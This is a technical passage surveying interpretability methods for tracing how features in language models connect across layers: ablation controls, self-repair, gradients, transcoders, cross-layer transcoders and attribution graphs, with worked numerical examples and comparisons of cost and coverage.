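Studies of larger parts of models show that the effect of a change can depend on the route it takes through the model. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines an attention head that depends on the output of the model's first block. Replacing that output changed where the head attended. But sending only the difference between the original and replacement outputs straight into the head's input, with everything else unchanged, had an effect of exactly 0.0 in models of three sizes. The information must have reached the head through other components.

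*Beyond Importance* (2026) describes a similar test of factual recall. The experiment replaced the first MLP's output with its output on another prompt, then held the attention and MLP outputs of the late layers at their normal values. Holding them fixed undid 82% of the replacement's effect. It would have made no difference if the late layers had merely passed the content along, so most of the influence ran through computation in those layers.

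Fixing block outputs is itself an intervention, because it combines an edited stream with outputs computed from the original one. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), fixing four attention heads that seemed to transmit another head's influence reduced the effect of removing that head by only 3.0%, while fixing four control heads increased it by 4.1%. Since the control change was at least as large, the 3.0% reduction can't be taken as a small but real share of the influence. For matched features, a suitable control would be to fix blocks that have no apparent connection to the later feature.

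### Self-repair

After a feature is removed, later components often change their output and restore part of what was lost. This effect, called self-repair, can make an important feature look unimportant. In the running example, suppose removing the predecessor directly lowers the later feature's pre-activation by 4, and the MLP then writes 3 units more. The pre-activation falls only from 6 to 5, and the later feature stays on. With the block outputs fixed, the pre-activation would fall to 2, so comparing the two runs shows that self-repair occurred.

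Redundancy can produce the same observed result, but holding the outputs fixed doesn't reveal it, because a redundant feature makes its contribution whether or not the other feature is present. Detecting redundancy requires removing both.

Self-repair can happen as early as the next layer, so it can affect tests on neighbouring layers. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what each layer adds to the stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, including Gemma and Llama 3, neighbouring contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer partly reversed the one before. The pattern was absent in GPT-2, the model Balcells and colleagues used.

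When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer wrote in the removed direction instead, most clearly in the earlier layers. They caution that such extreme edits put the model in states that don't occur in normal use, and that the response to removal may come from a separate mechanism.

They also approximated the next layer's response by a linear map. An edit $\Delta$ to the layer's input along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$ changes the layer's output by roughly $(1 + \lambda)\Delta$. In the cases with strong reversal, many of the main directions had eigenvalues near −1, so the next layer cancels them almost entirely. Removing a feature along such a direction would therefore hardly change the stream after that layer. The experiment used whole layer contributions rather than SAE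 features, so it is unknown how often this affects matched features.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that what looks like repair is often not a reaction to the removal at all. They identified one or two neurons in each of four language models that carry much of the model's judgement on whether a statement is true. They then varied the strength $\lambda$ of the neurons' signal and measured how much other components, later in the model, contributed to the correct verdict. A value of 1 is the normal signal, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Within this range, most contributions followed a straight line:

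$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma \lambda$$

A component with $\mathrm{own} = 1$ and $\gamma = -3$ contributes −2 in the normal model, which works against the verdict. When the signal is removed, it contributes 1. An ablation would therefore make it look like a backup that switched on, even though its response to the signal never changed. Of the 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These counts cover only components chosen for their links to words for true and false, on a single task.

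Ahmad and colleagues left some intermediate strengths out of the fit, and the straight lines also predicted the contributions at those strengths. This makes it less likely that the components switch on suddenly, but it doesn't rule out other smooth responses.

Ablating a feature by setting its activation to zero tests only one value, which may not be the most relevant. If a feature fires at 8 on plural subjects and at 3 on singular ones, neither kind of sentence produces a value of zero. Where they can, Marks and colleagues use pairs of prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and give the feature the value it has on the other prompt. This tests whether the difference between the two prompts matters. Testing several values would also show whether a later feature responds gradually or switches on at a threshold.

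### Whether the effect belongs to that feature

Subtracting any large vector from the residual stream can disturb the model, so an ablation needs a comparison with features that should have no effect. Liu and Deng paired each feature linked to a particular output word with another feature of matched strength that fired at the same position but had no such link. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, removing the linked feature changed the word's score more than removing the other feature did.

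*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) applies the same idea to groups of features. Removing nine features selected for one task cut the model's accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. As a control, removing nine other features that fired about as often and as strongly left accuracy at 93.6% on average. The random pick in the Gemma experiment is a weaker control, since all five candidates resemble the later feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* recommends dividing the drop in the intended target by the average change in everything else. A ratio near 1 would mean the removal affected the target about as much as everything else.

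The effect of removing a feature can also depend on which SAE the feature came from. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* tested this in two vision models by removing a feature and separately removing its closest match from an SAE trained on the same layer with another seed. A pair passed if the difference between the two resulting changes in the model's output was at most half the size of the change from removing the original feature. In three settings, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the matches were shuffled.

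Similar directions weren't enough. In the setting with the lowest pass rate, 208 of the 512 pairs with encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 still failed. A better predictor was the difference between what the two features added to the stream across all the images, relative to the first feature's contribution:

$$1 + r^2 - 2 r c \rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ the cosine between the features' activations and $r$ the ratio of their overall strengths. Two equally strong features with $c = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.7$ score 0.67, well above the limit of 0.25. Their decoder directions are nearly the same, but they activate on different inputs, so removing one has a different effect from removing the other. In each setting, a rule based on this limit predicted the wrong outcome for only 23 to 34 of 2,560 pairs.

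A link between language-model features may therefore pass an ablation test with one SAE and fail it with another. Repeating the test with matches from several SAE seeds is a remedy for both vision and language models, though the numbers from vision models don't carry over directly.

### Steering through several layers

Laptev and colleagues also used their flow graphs to change what Gemma writes. To suppress a science theme, they started with ten features, including gravity, dark matter and quantum theory. They traced these through the model and kept the related features whose descriptions stayed on topic. Gemma then continued a sentence about problems in theoretical physics, and GPT-4o mini rated how scientific and how coherent the text was.

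Removing features from many layers scored higher than removing only the initial ten, on a measure that combined the absence of the theme with coherence. It also worked over a wider range of strengths. Adding features in several layers usually strengthened a chosen theme too, but could make the text less coherent. In a small further test on research methods, the best layer was layer 5, which had contained none of the initial features. Laptev and colleagues note that they hadn't tuned the settings properly, so this result could change.

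These results suggest that flow graphs help find features for steering. However, editing many layers is a larger intervention than editing a few features, and the researchers selected the features partly by reading their descriptions. A fairer comparison would use the same number of features from the same layers, chosen by description alone. Several edits might also work better than one just because later layers rebuild content that an early edit removed. Laptev and colleagues connect the results to self-repair and suggest that removing features early gives later layers time to recover general linguistic information.

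Successful steering is no evidence of how the model computed the features. The earlier one-neuron layer wrote the same direction $C$ whether it read $A$ and $B$ or $D$ and $E$. If we add $C$ to the stream after that layer, the rest of the model receives the same vector and produces the same output in both cases, because the effect depends on how later layers use $C$.

Removing features early in a flow graph doesn't solve this problem either. The particle-physics feature in layer 4 of Gemma could influence the output by a route that bypasses the gauge-boson feature in layer 17. To test the link, one could remove the layer-4 feature and measure the change in the layer-17 feature, controlling for the direct route through the residual stream. One could then restore the layer-17 feature to its normal strength while keeping the layer-4 feature removed. If restoring it had no effect on the output,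 the layer-4 feature's influence did not pass through it, even if the graph worked well for steering.

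## Methods that trace the computation itself

Decoder matching takes the dot product of two features' decoder (write) directions, $d_i \cdot d_j$. A block responds to what it reads, so a search for a later feature's inputs should instead take the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder direction and the later feature's encoder (read) direction, $d_i \cdot e_j$.

This change isn't enough with ordinary SAEs. In the one-neuron layer, the SAE for the stream after the MLP has a feature that reads $C$, the direction the MLP has just written. Since $C$ is orthogonal to the real inputs $A$ and $B$, the new product is 0 for both, as the old one was. The encoder reads the MLP's output, so the product doesn't capture the computation inside the MLP. To capture that computation, one can differentiate the real MLP or train a sparse substitute whose features read the MLP's input and write its output.

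### Gradients through the real MLP

Let $z_i$ be the activation of a feature before the MLP and $z_j$ the activation of a feature after it. A common estimate of how much the first contributes to the second on a given token is

$$z_i \, \frac{\partial z_j}{\partial z_i}$$

The derivative measures how strongly the later feature responds to a small change in the earlier one, and multiplying by $z_i$ scales this response to the earlier feature's full activation. One forward and one backward pass give the estimate for every earlier feature, whereas ablation needs a separate run for each.

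In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues use gradients of this kind to connect SAE features and reconstruction errors into a graph for a chosen behaviour. Because the derivative goes through the model's own weights, the method can link an input feature to an output feature even when their directions are very different. It can also trace effects through attention from features at other tokens.

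The estimate fails where the response levels off. For example, the OR version of the one-neuron layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$. If only $A$ is present, at strength 2, the output is 1. Small changes to $A$ don't affect the output, so the derivative and the estimated contribution are both 0, even though removing $A$ would lower the output from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients corrects this by averaging the derivative over strengths from 0 to 2. Multiplying the average, 0.5, by the strength of 2 gives the correct contribution of 1, but the method requires several more passes.

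A second problem, which averaging doesn't solve, is that the derivative applies to only one input. In the AND version, $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$, the derivative with respect to $A$ is 1 when both features are present and 0 when the neuron is off. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give a more realistic example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose a feature for Polish surnames drives a later feature on one text. This doesn't show whether English surnames would drive it too, or whether Polish surnames are ever present without the later feature firing. An average over many texts would no longer describe what happened on any one of them.

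Farnik and colleagues also keep the real MLP, but they change the SAEs on either side of it. They train these two Jacobian SAEs together with a penalty on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all output features with respect to all input features. The penalty pushes each output feature to depend on only a few input features. If 32 features are active on each side for a given token, the relevant part of the matrix has 1,024 entries, and ideally most are close to zero.

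This makes the dependence easier to read without replacing any part of the model, but the dependence is still measured by derivatives at one input, for one MLP at a time. If an output feature depends on few inputs after this training, the model's computation may be simple there, or the penalty may have produced features that make it look simple.

### Transcoders

Dunefsky and colleagues instead replace the MLP with a *transcoder*. It has the same form as an SAE, but it reads the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

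$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\, x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\text{loss} = \left\| \mathrm{MLP}(x) - \mathrm{TC}(x) \right\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The second term of the loss keeps the number of active features small. A transcoder feature reads from the MLP's input and writes to its output, so it can represent a step of computation. A single feature that reads $A + B$ with a bias of −1 and writes $C$ would reproduce the toy neuron exactly.

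Now take feature $i$ in an earlier transcoder and feature $j$ in a later one. Because the stream adds everything up, the direct contribution of $i$ to the pre-activation of $j$ at the same token is

$$z_i \, (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

apart from normalisation, which rescales all of a token's contributions alike. If feature $i$ has an activation of 3 and $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.4, it contributes 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Suppose one other feature and the bias make up the rest:

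| Source | Activation | $d_i \cdot e_j$ | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.2 |
| Feature 2 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Bias | | | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 0.6 |

The later feature fires at 0.6. Without feature 1 the total would be 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, and without feature 2 it would be 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so at these strengths the later feature is an AND of the two. The calculation shows both which features are inputs and how they combine. At other strengths the function may differ. If feature 1 fired at 8, it would contribute 3.2, enough to activate the later feature without feature 2.

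Only $z_i$ depends on the text. The product $d_i \cdot e_j$ comes from the transcoders' weights, so it is the same on every input, unlike the gradient through a real MLP. Dunefsky and colleagues also use the weights to describe features without any text, by taking the dot product of a feature's encoder direction with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", mostly the endings of Polish and other European surnames.

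They compared transcoders with SAEs in GPT-2 small and two Pythia models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. At a given sparsity, replacing an MLP with a transcoder harmed the model's predictions no more than replacing the MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction of it. They had tuned the learning rate on transcoders, which may have given transcoders an advantage. In a blind rating of 50 features of each kind from one layer of Pythia-410M, they found a clear pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features. These results suggest that transcoder features are not much harder to interpret than SAE features, though the sample is too small to show which kind is easier.

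A better test of the traced connections is to predict what a feature responds to before seeing examples. Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features in layer 8 of GPT-2 small and tried to work out their meaning without reading any text on which they fired. For feature 355, features for semicolons contributed most at the current token. Features for a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens also contributed through attention. The researchers guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in citations, and its strongest examples included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". Because they guessed before seeing the examples, they could not have fitted the guess to the answer, as one can fit a flow graph to a known steering result. The evidence is still a handful of case studies, and Dunefsky and colleagues say more systematic analysis would strengthen it.

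They also traced how GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. First-layer features for two-digit numbers feed features in layer 10 through an attention head in layer 9. The layer-10 features respond to years in certain ranges and raise the scores of later years. Across 100 such prompts, keeping only the most variable transcoder features worked better than keeping the same number of MLP neurons, as long as fewer than 24 were kept. The 24th feature raised the scores of all years about equally, and adding it sharply reduced performance. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model, so it missed some of the computation.

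### One feature for many layers

When each MLP has its own transcoder, an idea repeated across several layers has a separate feature in each of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", where one path has seven steps, each a feature for Copenhagen. If any of these features were missing, the path would break at that step.

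Their remedy is the *cross-layer transcoder*. Each feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The prediction for the MLP output of layer $l$ is therefore a sum over the features of all layers up to $l$:

$$\hat{m}^{(l)} = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{(k \to l)}\, z^{(k)}$$

Each feature here reads from only one layer, whereas a crosscoder feature can read from several. The direct link from feature $i$ to a later feature $j$ adds up everything $i$ writes before $j$ reads. If $i$ writes in three layers, and its decoder directions there have dot products of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 with $e_j$, the total is 0.4, so an activation of 3 again contributes 1.2.

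Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on a small 18-layer model and on Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens, and each edge is one node's contribution to another. They hold attention patterns and normalisation at their values from the original run. The remaining computation is linear up to each feature's threshold, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its pre-activation.

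### How the 18-layer model completes an acronym

Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues traced the completion back to the words of the prompt.

Three features are active on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but here they all influence the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one group. Attention carries information from this group to the end of the prompt, where it activates features for saying a word that starts with D. "Analytics" and "Group" activate similar features for an A in second place and a G in third. From about layer 13 on, these features activate others for saying "DA" and "DAG", which raise the score of the final token. Features for being inside an acronym and for an N at the start of one also support the answer.

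Decoder matching could hardly have found these links, which join unlike directions at different tokens.

To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of a group's activations in the real model and measured the effect on later groups. Suppressing the group for each word weakened the features for its letter, and suppressing the group for either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features for saying "DA", as the graph predicts. The tests are not fully independent checks of the graph. The researchers used the range of layers in which suppressing each group had the largest effect on the output, so the effect sizes are close to a best case. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, as in the graph.

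Simplifying the graph also takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues first pruned it with an algorithm that typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then grouped the remaining nodes by hand, because no automatic method they tried covered all the cases.

### Why a new feature may need an intermediate step

The read directions also limit what one step can compute. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph contains features that combine particular parts of the two numbers, such as a first number ending in 6 and a second ending in 9, followed by features for the sum. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model can't compute the sum directly from the two numbers.

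Suppose a feature adds up one contribution from each number and a bias, so that its pre-activation for $x + y$ is $p(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$. Then

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive too, so the feature would also fire on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Features for particular combinations avoid this problem, because a later feature can fire on any of the combinations that add up to 5.

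Interventions broadly support this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the exact digits.

### The right answer by another route

A transcoder learns to reproduce an MLP's output on text, and there may be several ways to do this. If feature $D$ is present in ordinary text exactly when $A$ and $B$ both are, a transcoder feature that reads only $D$ and writes $C$ would predict the AND neuron's output perfectly. The graph would then link $D$ to $C$, although the neuron doesn't use $D$. Only inputs that separate the three features, or an intervention on them, would reveal the mistake.

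The substitute is also imperfect on ordinary text. Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP of the 18-layer model with their largest cross-layer transcoder, which has 10 million features. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They chose prompts on which the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the match rate would probably be higher on easier text.

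For a single prompt, adding the missing part of each MLP output as a fixed *error node* restores the exact output. Suppose the MLP writes 10 units along some direction and the transcoder features supply 7. The error node supplies the other 3. If an earlier feature is then changed so that the real MLP writes 4 units while the transcoder features supply 5, the error node still adds 3, and the graph predicts 8 instead of 4. Agreement on the original prompt is therefore guaranteed and is not evidence that the graph has the right mechanism.

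Error nodes have no incoming edges, so tracing stops at them, and longer paths lose more of the influence. If 20% of the input to every node comes from errors, a path of two steps keeps 64% of the influence and a path of four steps keeps 41%. Ameisen and colleagues use the term "replacement score" for the share of influence on the output that one can trace back to the prompt's tokens. In one pair of graphs for the same prompt, this score was 0.61 with the cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The average share of input that didn't come from errors was almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78.

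Other groups have built such graphs. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the method. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) report replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B with their open-source training library.

The errors vary across layers. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model. With the same number of active features in every layer, the transcoders left 5% to 12% of the variance of the MLP outputs unexplained in the first few layers, but more than 40% in layers 15 to 19. Allocating a shared total of 360 active features per token across the layers reduced the average from 27.64% to 27.07%, and reduced the unexplained variance in the middle layers by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points.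 A cross-layer transcoder with JumpReLU, the activation function that Ameisen and colleagues use, left 32.17% unexplained. A graph for this model is therefore likely to miss the most computation in the middle layers, where one might hope to see abstract features form.

Interventions can test whether the graph describes the real model. Ameisen and colleagues took pairs of features, computed the influence of one on the other along all paths in the graph, and compared it with the effect of removing the first feature in the real model. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the graph's version of the model and in the real one, the results one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8. However, the squared error was already about 0.4 of the size of the effect, and the discrepancies compounded over further layers. Larger dictionaries made this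 somewhat worse. Links over short distances are therefore a fairly good guide to what the model does, but researchers need to test long paths separately.

### Steps that a cross-layer feature skips

The cross-layer design shortens paths by removing repetition, but it can also remove real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the separate transcoders show Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the city and country features keep reinforcing each other through the layers. The cross-layer transcoder lets features in layer 1 write the later Copenhagen content directly, so its graph omits this exchange. If the model does pass information back and forth this way, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism even though its output is right. On a similar prompt, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

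This matters for any claim about the layer where a feature appears. A feature in an early layer can write to every later MLP, so a cross-layer transcoder can place features early with little penalty. Zhuo and colleagues found that with their method, layer 3 averaged 13.8 active features per token, although that layer is easy to reconstruct, while the last layer averaged only 0.9. Earlier features reconstruct much of what the last MLPs write. A count of these features by depth would suggest that the last layer computes almost nothing new, partly because of how the transcoder distributes its active features across layers.

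Researchers can check a link between features by comparing separate and cross-layer transcoders on the same prompt. If the link appears with both, it doesn't depend on the choice of transcoder. If the two disagree about an intermediate step, researchers can suppress the disputed feature in the real model and see whether the later feature changes.

### From one prompt to the whole model

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt. The weights $d_i \cdot e_j$ don't depend on the prompt, so they could give a more general account, but Ameisen and colleagues found that the largest of them often connect features with no apparent relation. Millions of features share the same residual stream, so many pairs overlap by chance, and an overlap has no effect if the two features are never active together.

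They therefore weight each product by how active the earlier feature is when the later one fires:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]} \; (d_i \cdot e_j)$$

If the earlier feature has a weighted average activation of 3 and the product is 0.4, the score is 1.2. A pair with a product of 0.9 but a weighted average of 0.01 scores 0.009. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this filtering removed many unrelated connections and kept some of the sensible ones.

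The filtered scores are easier to interpret, but they share some of the weakness of activation matching. Ameisen and colleagues note that feature pairs with extremely small weights can get high scores only because they often fire together. The average also makes strong inhibition look weak, because when one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together.

The alternative is to cover a narrow set of prompts thoroughly. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 addition problems with two numbers from 0 to 99 and kept only the features active on at least ten of them. Most of the remaining connections made arithmetical sense. Such results apply to the whole task, not just to 36 + 59, but they don't show what the same features do in other text.

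### What attention carries, and where it looks

Transcoders replace only the MLPs. To follow a feature through an attention head, Dunefsky and colleagues take the attention weight from the original run and treat it as a constant. The contribution of feature $i$ at an earlier token $s$ to feature $j$ at token $t$, through one head, is then

$$\alpha_{ts}\; z_i(s)\; \big(e_j \cdot W_{OV}\, d_i\big)$$

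where $\alpha_{ts}$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's value and output matrix. In the sentence about Anna's journey from Tallinn to Riga, suppose the Estonia feature has an activation of 3 at "Tallinn", the head gives that token 94% of its attention, and the last factor is 0.4. The contribution is 0.94 × 3 × 0.4, or about 1.13. Unlike decoder matching, this calculation finds both the source feature and the source token, even when the head rotates the direction.

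The calculation takes the 94% as given, so it leaves out whatever made the head attend to "Tallinn". In the acronym graph, the word "National" has hardly any influence on the answer. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by directing attention, an effect their method leaves out. Their interventions also hold attention fixed, so they can't detect this effect either.

One can extend the attribution to the attention score. If the vectors at both tokens are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

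$$x_t^\top W_{QK}\, x_s = \sum_{m,n} z_m(t)\, z_n(s)\; \big(d_m^\top W_{QK}\, d_n\big) + \text{terms with errors and biases}$$

Suppose a feature at "city" that directs attention to places has an activation of 2, and a feature at "Tallinn" that marks it as a place of departure has an activation of 2.5. If the product of their directions through $W_{QK}$ is 1, the pair contributes 5 to the attention score. With 100 active features at each token, there are 10,000 such pairs for every head and every pair of tokens.

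The attention a token gets depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If "Tallinn" scores 5 and the other nine tokens score 0, "Tallinn" gets 94% of the attention. If one of the others also scores 5, "Tallinn" gets 49%. A complete account therefore has to explain the other tokens' low scores as well.

Liu and Deng compute the two halves of this product separately. They multiply the direction that an SAE feature writes by the next layer's query weights, to measure how it changes which earlier tokens a token attends to, and by the key weights, to measure how it changes which later tokens attend to that token. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this involvement in attention is greatest in the middle layers. The calculation requires no text and can identify features that probably steer attention. Finding which features at different tokens interact still requires multiplying the halves together,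 which the LessWrong post on Gemma 2's attention features sets out to do for one layer.

Draye and colleagues, whose library also freezes attention, call attention attribution an important next step and cite 2025 work on it by Kamath and colleagues. A more radical option is to train models to use sparse attention, which Barez and colleagues class among the methods that build interpretability into a model. If each head attended to only a few tokens, there would be fewer connections between tokens to explain. But this training changes the model, so an explanation of the sparse version would apply to the original only if both used the same mechanism.

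### Training features to predict the next layer

Another way to get clear links is to train for them. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the features of each layer to predict which features will be active in the next. The encoder turns the stream entering layer $t$ into a sparse list of features, $z^{(t)}$. The decoder uses the list to predict the stream after the layer, and the next layer's encoder turns that prediction into a predicted list:

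$$\hat{x}^{(t+1)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(t)} z^{(t)} + b_{\text{dec}}^{(t)}, \qquad \hat{z}^{(t+1)} = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)} \hat{x}^{(t+1)} + b_{\text{enc}}^{(t+1)}\big)$$

The loss is the squared difference between $\hat{z}^{(t+1)}$ and the list computed from the real stream. Training has two phases. In the first, the features learn to predict the next layer's vectors, with 64 features active at a time. In the second, they learn to predict the next layer's features, with 32 active at a time, starting from the last layer and working backwards. The last layer learns to preserve the model's output, which ties the training of the earlier layers to that output.

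Kaneko and colleagues measure the links by multiplying each feature's write direction by the read directions of the next layer and calculating what share of the total goes to the five strongest successors. In GPT-2 Large, the share averaged 0.545 for the new method, 0.374 for crosscoders and 0.231 for ordinary SAEs. The new method had the highest share in all eight models they tested.

Training aims at this kind of correspondence, so a high score partly reflects the training objective. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and write that their correspondence scores "cannot independently establish interpretability". In one control, they used the unchanged stream as the prediction for the next layer. A linear map from one layer's pre-activations to the next still explained 32.3% of the variance, compared with 58.7% for the new method, so some of the correspondence only reflects how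 little the stream changes. In another control, they trained an unrestricted matrix to map one list of features to the next. The five strongest successors took an even larger share, 0.766, but the pre-activations predicted each other no better than with the unchanged stream, so concentrated links don't by themselves show that the features correspond.

Kaneko and colleagues regard interventions as their main independent evidence. In seven of the eight models, removing the most active features changed the output more with their method than with the strongest competing method, and steering worked better in 15 of 16 comparisons. These results support the claim that the features affect the output, but they don't test whether a feature in one layer causes its successor in the next.

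The links look plausible. A feature in layer 14 of GPT-2 Large for praise such as "excellent performance" keeps a strong successor up to layer 17, while a feature for speech splits into one for the content and one for the attribution. In a small test with 50 features, a language model judged that 72% had the same meaning as their strongest successor, compared with 48% for the strongest competing method and 2% for random pairs. However, this test favours features that persist, since a newly computed feature should differ in meaning from its inputs.

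The design has the same bias because the decoder predicts the whole stream after the layer, including everything the layer left unchanged. A strong link can therefore mean only that the content was already there. The encoder also reads only the current token. If attention brings in information about Estonia from the start of the sentence, the method can predict it only from information at the current token that tends to occur with it. The link would then lead to a correlate of the information about Estonia rather than its source.

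### Cost, coverage and the kind of link

Once the SAEs are trained, matching needs by far the least compute of any method. Comparing every pair of features across two dictionaries of 16,400 features each takes about 270 million dot products, which a single graphics processor (GPU) can compute in seconds. The methods that model computation need either new training or a separate analysis for every prompt.

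Kaneko and colleagues report that training for Gemma 2 2B on one GPU took 8.2 hours for ordinary SAEs, 12.3 for their own method and 34.4 for a cross-layer transcoder. The last figure seems low. A cross-layer transcoder needs a decoder for every pair of earlier and later layers, which means about 30 billion weights at the width they give. At two bytes each, the weights alone would take up 60 of the GPU's 80 gigabytes. Draye and colleagues needed 17 hours on eight newer GPUs to train a cross-layer transcoder for the smaller Llama 3.2 1B, with 65,536 features per layer and less than a third as much text. By the same calculation, that transcoder has about 20 billion weights, for a model with about one billion. Researchers can share trained transcoders, as Zhuo and colleagues have done for Qwen3-8B-Base, so not every user has to train their own.

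| Method | How it links two features | Can it find sources at other tokens? | What a strong link supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder matching | Write direction against write direction | No | Both features write similar content |
| Gradients between SAE features | Response of the real model to a small change | Yes | Influence on this input, near its actual values |
| Jacobian SAEs | The same, across one MLP with features trained for sparse dependence | No | Influence through that MLP on this input |
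| Transcoders | Write direction against read direction | Yes, with attention fixed | The later feature reads the earlier one in the substitute model |
| Cross-layer transcoders | The same, summed over several layers | Yes, with attention fixed | The same, but real intermediate steps may be missing |
| Sparse-to-sparse learning | Write direction against read direction, after joint training | No | The earlier feature helps predict the later one |

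A flow graph covers every feature in every layer, with a single set of links for all texts. An attribution graph covers only one output on one prompt, but it includes the strength of each contribution and marks the parts of the computation it can't explain. The attribution graph is the better starting point for finding what the model computed a new feature from, because its links at least go from what one feature writes to what another reads. These links are still predictions about the real model, which researchers can test by changing the earlier feature in that model and measuring the later one.
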